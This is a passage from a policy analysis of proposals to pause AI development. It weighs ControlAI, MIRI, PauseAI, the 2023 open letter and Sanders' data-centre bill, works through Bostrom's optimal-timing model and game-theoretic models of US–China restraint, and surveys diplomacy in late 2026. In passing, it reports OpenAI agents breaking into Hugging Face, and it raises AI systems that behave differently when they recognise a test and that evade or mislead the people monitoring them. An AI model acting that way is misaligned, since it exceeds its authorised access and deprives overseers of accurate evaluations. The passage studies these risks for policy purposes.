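But Wood is counting on smoothly upgrading today's passive AI until it can provide everyone with green energy, nutritious food, healthcare and education. Whether a pause allows this depends on which steps it forbids. ControlAI would let general models improve up to the human level, as long as they didn't violate its other prohibitions. MIRI would largely confine progress to narrow applications. Wood's claim is therefore more plausible under ControlAI's rules, which also leave more room for dangerous surprises.

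Nobody knows how far narrow AI can go. Protein shapes were a good problem for it because scientists had a large set of correct answers for a system to learn from, but they have no such set for deciding which theory of ageing deserves ten years of research. Wood writes in his article that passive AI "can in fact" deliver the major benefits, but he gives no evidence for it there. He was more cautious in a written reply to a webinar audience that had asked whether limits on AI would also limit its help with climate change. He said that people should promote "the possibility of narrow AI making decisive contributions".

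A pause could be worthwhile even if the claim is only partly true. If passive AI delivered only half of the benefits, a successful pause would delay the rest, and people would have to weigh that delay against the reduction in risk. Someone with an incurable disease could reasonably weigh the two differently from a healthy person. MIRI's researchers accept that their treaty would mean giving up some useful abilities, but think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the loss.

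Keeping AI below the level of ASI would not make it safe either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, Wood warns that the few people who control systems close to AGI could be as serious a danger as misaligned ASI. An ASI pause would leave them in control of those systems unless governments added other rules.

### Dangerous abilities from permitted work

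Wood concedes that a change the list permits could unexpectedly make an AI system catastrophically dangerous. Researchers understand only poorly how new abilities emerge from apparently simpler systems and what those abilities might lead to. They also don't know how far today's AI is from human-level general reasoning.

This is a serious objection to any list of forbidden steps. ControlAI's regulator could approve a model because its developer expected no dangerous abilities, and then discover that the developer was wrong. MIRI's low compute limit leaves a larger margin for error, but the size of that margin is a guess. A list would be certain to include every dangerous step only if it forbade all general improvements, as an all-AI pause does.

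Wood proposes developing a "science of intelligence", with a matching "metrology", or science of measurement, to predict what a new AI system can do before anyone switches it on. Developers can currently state how much compute they will use, but they cannot reliably predict from that which abilities the system will have. A useful theory would have to make these predictions, with estimates of their uncertainty, for new training methods as well as familiar ones.

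*A Narrow Path* also calls for this science, but places it in the third and final phase. That order is awkward because the first phase already forbids systems that surpass human intelligence or can break out of their environment, and a regulator needs good measurements to apply those rules. Wood is right that the work should start urgently. MIRI's draft makes a small start, since the Coalition Technical Body could test models that developers train within the limits, see what abilities they reach at each level of compute, and revise the thresholds accordingly.

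Better measurement would also help with the problem of ending a pause. Finke suggests that if governments could define dangerous abilities precisely, they could ban those permanently and allow everything else. They would then not need to limit compute as a stand-in for danger, or decide when to relax that limit. Finke thinks this is possible but unsolved, partly because nobody has defined capability levels in a way that developers could not game.

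The research would carry its own risks. If a theory could predict which training methods produce dangerous abilities, a reckless developer could use it to choose those methods, so a treaty might have to restrict some of the science it depended on. An AI system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Wood worries that new systems could evade or mislead the people monitoring them. If they did, a regulator might greatly underestimate a system's abilities.

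## A global pause on all new AI

A pause on all new AI doesn't require officials to identify which advances lead toward ASI, because it forbids every platform-level improvement. People can keep using the AI they already have. Officials still have to distinguish improving the underlying systems from merely using them, which is harder than it seems.

### What counts as a platform-level improvement

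Wood gives no examples of platform-level improvements, but a larger general-purpose model that is better than its predecessor at most tasks would clearly be one. A pause on all new AI would forbid a laboratory from training such a model, even if the model were nowhere near ASI and passed every safety test. A school could still start using an existing chatbot to mark homework, because this doesn't change the underlying system.

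A cheaper model of equal ability is harder to classify. Suppose a company discovers how to match its best model at a tenth of the running cost. Each answer is no better than before, so in one sense capability has not improved. But for the same money, the company can now run ten times as many copies or let the model work ten times as long on each problem. It could probably also use the discovery to build a stronger model at the old price. Given its purpose, the pause should probably forbid the cheaper model, though Wood's wording leaves this unclear.

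The wording of a pause gives the least guidance when the model stays the same but the software around it improves. A programmer can let a model search the web, keep notes, check its own work or divide a job among hundreds of copies without changing its weights. Tan, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers increasingly make models more capable by using more compute to answer questions, which a pause on training does not prevent. A pause meant to stop every general advance would have to cover both better tools and this extra compute. But then a hospital technician who connects a model to the patient database might need permission, and officials would be supervising a large part of the software industry.

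Wood's label, "Pause all new AI", would forbid a new model that only finds tumours in scans and is trained by standard methods. His definition seems to allow it, because the model is not a general advance. The definition is the better guide, but it could also allow a method invented for one narrow purpose that later turns out to work for general models. For example, Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate text.

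If a regulator interpreted the pause narrowly, general capability could still rise through cheaper models and better tools. A broad interpretation could stop many products that nobody considers dangerous.

### Calls for a pause that stop short of this one

People who call for an AI pause rarely mean a pause on all new AI. The best-known call is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023 signed by more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's 2026 Senate bill, quotes the letter's demand that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Under these terms, laboratories could have kept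 building models up to GPT-4's level, making them cheaper and giving them better tools. They could also have resumed training more powerful systems after six months without having learned anything about how to make ASI safe.

PauseAI (2025), a campaign group, proposes a treaty to halt training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The halt would cover any general model that meets one of three conditions:

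- it has more than 10¹² parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

The test score is a recent addition. PauseAI (2024) instead covered any model its developers expected to be more capable than GPT-4, which is harder to measure. A test score can identify a model that is strong because of better methods rather than its size, but someone has to predict the score before training begins.

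PauseAI's proposal exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. General models below the limits could also continue to improve, although an international agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, perhaps a billion parameters. In Wood's terms, the proposal is an ASI pause because it forbids only the steps it lists.

PauseAI's long-term suggestions come closer to an all-AI pause. It expects that people will one day be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It would therefore consider limiting advances in computer hardware, as well as the publication of better training algorithms and of runtime improvements, which change what an existing model can do.

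Other strict proposals also leave room for new AI. *Article IV* of the draft treaty accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let some declared training runs proceed under monitoring. An international agency could halt a run if it saw worrying abilities. The moratorium proposed in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* would cover only frontier AI, so developers could keep improving less advanced models.

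A moratorium on data centres restricts construction, not research. Sanders' bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. It covers sites that develop or run AI at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes the aim as slowing AI so that democracy can catch up. The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that required federal review of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the economic gains, and prevented new data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment. Apart from the safety review, these conditions have little to do with ASI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine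 Democratic co-sponsors, but Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

Local politicians have moved faster. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had taken steps to pause data center construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium. It halts projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Some lawmakers thought this too weak, and by December a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul's desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

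Much of AI progress would continue even under a national construction ban. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, effective compute now grows about elevenfold each year, and better algorithms would still triple it each year if Sanders' bill froze hardware and spending in the United States. Laboratories could also shift existing chips from serving customers to training. Foreign companies could keep building, though the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar laws in order to slow them.

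| | All-AI pause | 2023 letter | PauseAI | Sanders' data-centre bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger general model | Forbidden | Forbidden if stronger than GPT-4 | Forbidden above the limits, unless developers can guarantee its safety | Allowed in existing data centres |
| Cheaper model of equal ability | Unclear, probably forbidden | Allowed up to GPT-4's level | Allowed below the limits | Allowed |
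| Better tools, same model | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed, with possible limits on publishing methods | Allowed |
| Specialised medical model | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in existing data centres |
| New use of an old model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| When it ends | When people know which improvements do not lead to ASI | After at least six months | When people can build such models safely and under democratic control | When Congress passes the required laws and ends it |

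### The argument for stopping everything

The argument for pausing all new AI is that nobody can tell in advance which improvement will lead to ASI, and nobody could undo the creation of an unsafe one. On this view, people should stop all improvements until they can tell which ones are dangerous.

Researchers cannot reliably predict what a new frontier model will be able to do, but they can roughly distinguish AI work that might lead to ASI from work that probably won't. A better program for spotting diseased crops, for example, is much less likely to lead to ASI than a new way of training general-purpose agents. Uncertainty about frontier models justifies banning the crop program only if officials are so bad at telling these kinds of work apart that any exemption would let dangerous work through.

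The case for a broad ban is stronger if the danger accumulates. Suppose each of 1,000 improvements has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an unstoppable slide toward ASI. An inspector who looked at them one at a time might approve them all, but the chance that at least one starts the slide is 63%. This calculation assumes the risk is spread evenly, though. If a few kinds of work carry nearly all of it, governments can remove most of the danger by banning only those, which is what an ASI pause tries to do.

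The claim that a mistake cannot be undone is convincing for ASI itself. Wood worries that reckless developers will expect to repair flaws as they appear, and then find "no way back" from one catastrophic failure. But most mistaken approvals would produce a system well short of ASI, and its developer could withdraw it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Some mistakes are harder to reverse, since nobody can recall a published algorithm or weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Recursive self-improvement could also leave very little time between the first sign of trouble and a system that people can no longer stop. Stopping early makes more sense if one expects those last steps to be fast.

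Even if both claims are true, whether all improvement should stop also depends on what people lose while they wait, and some of those losses are irreversible too.

### When extra time would help

The value of a pause depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to have helped safety researchers, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

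He is probably right about this kind of research. A six-month halt in 2023 would have delayed the more informative models by about six months, so researchers would have had no extra time to study them. A halt helps most if it extends the period in which models are strong enough for researchers to learn something important from them but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

But governments could have used the time in 2023 to write laws, train inspectors and begin negotiations, while fewer developers were close to the frontier. Amodei himself mentions public deliberation as a reason to slow down now. It is also unclear from his argument when development should stop, because each year's models will be more informative than the last, until one is too dangerous to study.

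The argument also doesn't support an all-AI pause, since companies would keep training new models under Amodei's pacing. Under an all-AI pause, researchers would study the same models year after year and presumably learn less each time. By contrast, David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, thinks that just slowing down will not prevent a disaster, according to Vennavally-Rao's *'State of emergency'* (2026). Amodei has since moved some way toward supporting a pause. On 6 December, six days after he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, he said that the world should aim for a "truly global, verifiable pause" if China takes part, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) reports.

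### What delay costs, and who pays

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, many people who would otherwise have lived will die during a long pause.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A pause could be blamed for only some of these deaths, because new medicines take years to test and distribute, and AI will not prevent every death. If AI would eventually have halved annual deaths, reaching that point one year later would mean about 31 million more deaths. The economic cost also grows with the length of the pause. If AI would have raised annual growth from 3% to 6%, the economy after a five-year pause would be about 13% smaller than it would have been without one.

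All the restrictive options would delay or prevent some of AI's benefits, but to different degrees. A sole developer might release its results slowly, because it has to prove each model safe and has no competitors. An ASI pause postpones the benefits that only ASI could provide, but scientists can keep improving narrow medical systems. Under an all-AI pause, they could only find new uses for existing models. Those uses could still be valuable, since hospitals and schools take years to adopt a technology, but the benefits would eventually run out.

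A pause would harm some people more than others. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have the most to gain from an early success and the least to lose from a failure. Someone who already has Alzheimer's disease cannot wait 20 years for a cure the way a healthy 25-year-old can. People in poor countries are younger on average, but Bostrom finds it plausible that they still have fewer years left than people in rich ones. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, these differences are a reason to develop superintelligence sooner.

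This argument assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits. If new treatments went mainly to people in rich countries for the first few decades, the poor would share the risk of extinction but receive little of the benefit. Some people would also gain from delay. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and people in those jobs might welcome more time to prepare.

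### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the dangers of ASI a serious academic subject. His 2026 paper compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient could die while waiting.

The basic model makes these assumptions:

- Only people who are alive now count, and only the length of their lives matters.
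- Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year.
- After a successful launch, everybody has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people live another 1,400 years on average.
- A failed launch kills everyone immediately.
- Safety work reduces the chance of failure by a fixed proportion each year.

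If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and launching has a probability *x* of failure, then launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected from never launching as long as *x* is below about 97%.

If people can wait, Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives them the most expected years of life. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of failure if the launch happened today, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best delay is

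*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative.

If the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year (*r* is about 0.105), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8.1 months. At the start, safety work removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year. Waiting carries a 2.5% annual chance of death, but this deprives people of a long future only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is about 2.0 points a year. Waiting is therefore slightly better at first. As the risk falls, safety work removes less of it each month, and after eight months the gain no longer exceeds the loss. People would then launch with an 18.6% chance that everyone dies.

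This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence extends the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, which increases the best delay in his formula from eight months to nearly 11 years. So anyone who doubts that ASI would soon defeat ageing can accept the rest of the model and still support a long pause.

Other changes matter less in this example. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If people also value extra years less as their lives get longer, the best delay is 1.1 years.

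The case for an all-AI pause depends heavily on how fast safety research proceeds during it. With an initial risk of 50%, the best choice in the basic model is to wait 9.4 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, but to launch at once if it falls by only a hundredth. Researchers confined to today's models might make progress at the slower rate. An all-AI pause could then lead to many deaths while making the eventual launch only a little safer.

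In a more elaborate version of the model, the speed of safety research can change. Bostrom expects research to speed up sharply when AGI becomes available, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. He expects it to slow again as they finish the easier tasks. In this version, the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, an all-AI pause today would come too early. But his advice depends on developers being able to stop once they have AGI, when competition may be fiercest and the system may already be able to improve itself.

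Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If an early pause seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that they needed. A pause could prolong the danger from existing AI that better systems would have helped to control. It could also become permanent through repeated extensions, or create a compute overhang, in which computing power builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

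### Objections to the model

Leaving out future people greatly changes the answer. Bostrom showed in earlier work that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity could survive for another million years. A ten-year delay would use up a hundred-thousandth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points.

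Binder (2021) gets a less extreme result in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* by including other threats to humanity's survival. Under his rule, people should wait as long as another year of safety work improves the odds of survival by more than the year's other dangers reduce them. In Bostrom's example, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any given year, the best delay under Binder's rule is about 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is 0.9% instead of 18.6%. If that chance is 0.5%, the best delay is about 14 years and the risk at launch is 4.5%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that selfish actors who care about their own survival would accept even more.

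Bostrom's treatment of living people is open to criticism too. He notes that the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. An 18.6% chance of extinction therefore counts the same as the certain death of 18.6% of humanity, about 1.5 billion people, in return for very long lives for everyone else. Most people would find that trade monstrous, which suggests that they care about more than how long people live on average.

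Haggstrom makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, doubting that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a reasonable demand, but pausing until a majority agrees also imposes a risk of death on people who may not have agreed to the pause, such as a patient who dies waiting for a cure.

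Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. One argued that if earlier generations had considered only the people alive at the time, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider concern for existing people the only correct standard, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible moral view. He added that people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait. This answers the point about family but not the one about the end of the world, which he left for a separate analysis.

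### Why it is the hardest option to sell

Wood hopes to win countries over with the benefits of passive AI, but a pause on all new AI would stop passive AI from improving. He thinks this would "shatter the credibility" of the promised benefits and make global agreement much harder to reach.

Bostrom's model gives another reason to think so. If people were confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90% without ASI, waiting 50 years for ASI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Narrow medical AI is one of the likelier sources of such a breakthrough. Under an ASI pause, scientists could keep using it to look for one, and any success would make the pause easier to bear. Under a strict all-AI pause, governments would have to ask the sick to wait until researchers understood which improvements are safe, while holding back the tools most likely to help them in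 the meantime.

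## Whether rival states would agree to restraint

Allowing only one developer worldwide, or adopting either pause, requires the consent of governments that distrust one another, above all those of the United States and China. Critics argue that no agreement would last because each government would gain by continuing development while the other stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when the critics are right.

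### Two kinds of dilemma

The critics are describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the case of ASI, the United States would race to win if China paused, and would race to avoid losing if China raced. China would reason the same way, and both would end up in a race that neither wanted.

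A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, looks similar but is easier to escape. Several hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. Similarly, a state in a trust dilemma prefers restraint if its rival also shows restraint, and races only if it expects its rival to race. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because neither state would want to change course alone.

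A treaty has to penalize cheating if rival states face a prisoner's dilemma, but if they face a trust dilemma, it may be enough for each side to see that the other is complying.

### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows what separates the two dilemmas. Two equally matched states each decide whether to pause or race. Winning is worth 100 to a state, losing to the rival −100, joint restraint 20 and a catastrophe −500. If anyone races, there is a catastrophe with probability *p*. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time, and a state that races alone always wins. A state can then expect these results:

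| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 20 | −100 − 400*p* |
| State races | 100 − 600*p* | −500*p* |

A state gains by breaking a joint pause if 100 − 600*p* is more than 20, or if *p* is below about 13%. If *p* is 5%, a state that breaks the pause expects 70 instead of 20. Its rival then races too, and each expects −25, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

If *p* is 20%, a state that breaks the pause expects −20, so joint restraint is stable. Joint racing is also stable, because each state expects −100 if both race and −180 if it alone stops. A state should therefore pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to pause. That threshold rises to 89% when *p* is 15% and falls to 41% when *p* is 30%. More dangerous technology makes restraint easier to sustain, but a state that is nearly certain its rival will race should still race.

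The 13% threshold depends on how bad a government considers catastrophe. If it considers catastrophe only twice as bad as losing to its rival (−200), breaking the pause is the better choice up to a risk of 27%. If it considers catastrophe 20 times as bad (−2,000), the threshold falls to 4%. Two governments with the same technical understanding of ASI could therefore disagree about whether to cheat.

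### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that states face a trust dilemma. It starts from two assumptions that people who favour a race usually make. The first is that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. The second is that states are rational, understand what ASI could do, and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should reject a race, for three reasons.

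The first is war, because a rival that understood ASI would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. This is the logic behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand the importance of ASI, but then it would have little reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but such large data centres would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety.

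The second reason is loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. A sudden jump would give developers the least time to adapt their control methods. Finally, even if the ASI could be controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions as over rival states. An American victory could then end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

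Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 points for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 2, and the rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think verification, the means of checking compliance, could be "far from perfect". But they assume that racing against a restrained rival is worth very little. In the worked example with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the required chance was six times as high.

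They also describe a case in which a rational state would race. The United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the country stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control, so it takes the 10% risk. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5% would reverse the decision, even if some risk of cheating remained.

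The argument is weaker for a government that is confident about safety. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. A leader could accept both of their assumptions, put the combined risk of war, loss of control and a coup at 5%, and still face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want security, but some leaders want dominance. If winning were worth 300 in the worked example instead of 100, a state would gain by breaking a pause at any risk up to 35%.

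### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues also allow for one state being ahead of the other. In their model, a front-runner and a laggard each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, which asked about very bad outcomes in general, so it is an informed guess. The rest of the model depends on four quantities: the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the cost of uncontrolled ASI, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI. Different values lead to four "worlds":

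- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would be so costly that each state pauses whatever the other does.
- In *Trust*, both states prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to race.
- In *Subversion*, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In *Preemption*, both states race, even if they know that the race will probably end in ruin. This is most likely when they are almost level.

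The condition for a stable joint pause is easiest to understand from the position of a state that is thinking of breaking it. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. Racing helps the state to win more often, and *g* is the share of its victories that it would owe to racing. Each of those victories gains it *W*. But in 15% of all its victories, it gets a catastrophe in place of the prize, which costs it 1 + *C*. It will keep to the pause if

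0.15 × (1 + *C*) ≥ *W* × *g*.

Both states must meet this condition. If they are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and uncertainty is low, then *g* is about 0.39. In that case, a joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if its rival raced. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about ASI has almost the same effect, because a state has less reason to race for a prize that may not exist.

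A threshold of 1.6 looks easy to meet, since most people would consider extinction far more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A government that accepted the 15% risk would therefore probably find itself in Trust or Safe Harmony. Yet Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", because states act on the danger they perceive and so far perceive too little. They think this is changing, citing warnings from scientists, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded. These are weak signs of readiness to stop, since a government can fund an institute without weakening its position in the race. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

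The model also makes a pause look more attractive than many real ones would be, because in the model a joint pause is temporary and one of the two states then wins safely. An actual ASI pause could last for decades without anyone learning how to build ASI safely. The model also treats each country as a single player, although a president facing an election may care more about the next four years than about the national interest over the next 40.

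### When states disagree about the risk

Both papers work best if the two governments see roughly the same danger. Suppose that in the worked example, one government puts *p*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, at 5% and the other puts it at 30%. The first will break a joint pause, because it expects 70 from racing and 20 from restraint. If the second knows this, it will race too despite that risk, because it expects −150 from racing and −220 from pausing alone. Joint restraint therefore requires each government to take the danger seriously and to believe that the other does too.

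A government might also trust its own engineers more than its rival's. It could estimate a 5% chance of disaster from its own ASI and 30% from the other country's, and conclude that it should build ASI first. Both governments could reason this way, and warnings about the danger of ASI would then make each more determined to do so.

Little evidence supports this confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These findings cast doubt on any claim to know that the risk is only 5%. But they don't show that the risk is above 13% either, so leaders can still choose the estimate that suits their policy.

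Critics have also offered evidence about China's intentions. The American Enterprise Institute noted that shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach ASI with more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build ASI, but American companies want the same, so it is weak evidence of whether either government would sign a treaty that bound both.

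### What governments said in late 2026

Many governments called for stronger control of AI when they met at the United Nations in September. On the 21st, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". UN scientists had warned in a new report of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Guterres also wanted the leading countries to share information about new safety risks and build a common framework for managing them. On the 23rd, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

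These proposals would mostly make careful development international. None of them would stop every country from building ASI.

Trump rejected even that much, telling the General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that he would not "stifle growth" (*Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, Xinhua, 2026). He compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about climate change. *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also promised the United States would win "superintelligence", his new name for all AI. Both game-theory papers predict a race when a player, like Trump, doubts the danger and expects to win.

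Yet within days, at a summit in Washington, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered these steps important. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) adds that it ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two governments also used different terms, with *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoting the White House on "SI incidents" and the Chinese government on "AI incidents".

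Plans for the hotline were still vague two months later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do less for a pause because neither government could use it to verify that the other had stopped training.

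Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails". By its account, the two leaders discussed superintelligence but not what the word meant. They would need to agree on a definition before they could ban superintelligence.

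China's public position is more favourable to cooperation than America's, but China has not offered to stop. Xi wants human control and coordination on safety. He also asked other leaders in Shenzhen to keep trade and technology development open, according to the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). That request is hard to reconcile with the chip restrictions that most designs for a pause would need. In early December, Asharq Al-Awsat reported that China supported a global framework to ensure AI safety. China risks little by supporting a framework that the United States refuses to join, so it is hard to know what China would accept if Trump changed his mind.

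Britain is trying to find terms that both might accept. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
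2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact would let many developers continue, so it belongs with careful development. But its first guardrail could become much stricter as AI advances. If nobody could show that people could step in and correct an ASI, a government that took the guardrail literally would have to forbid that ASI. The G20 is a better forum than a group of allies because it includes both the United States and China, but US membership also means that Trump could keep the country out of the compact or insist on weaker wording.

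Opinion polls suggest American voters would accept more restraint than their president does. In polling published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues also cite polls from 2023 in which about 60% supported a six-month pause and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The pollsters did not ask people to weigh a pause against higher prices, slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. There is little polling on limits to AI in most other countries, so nobody knows whether a treaty would be as popular there.

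### Whether a large lead helps

The United States has much more computing power than China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient.

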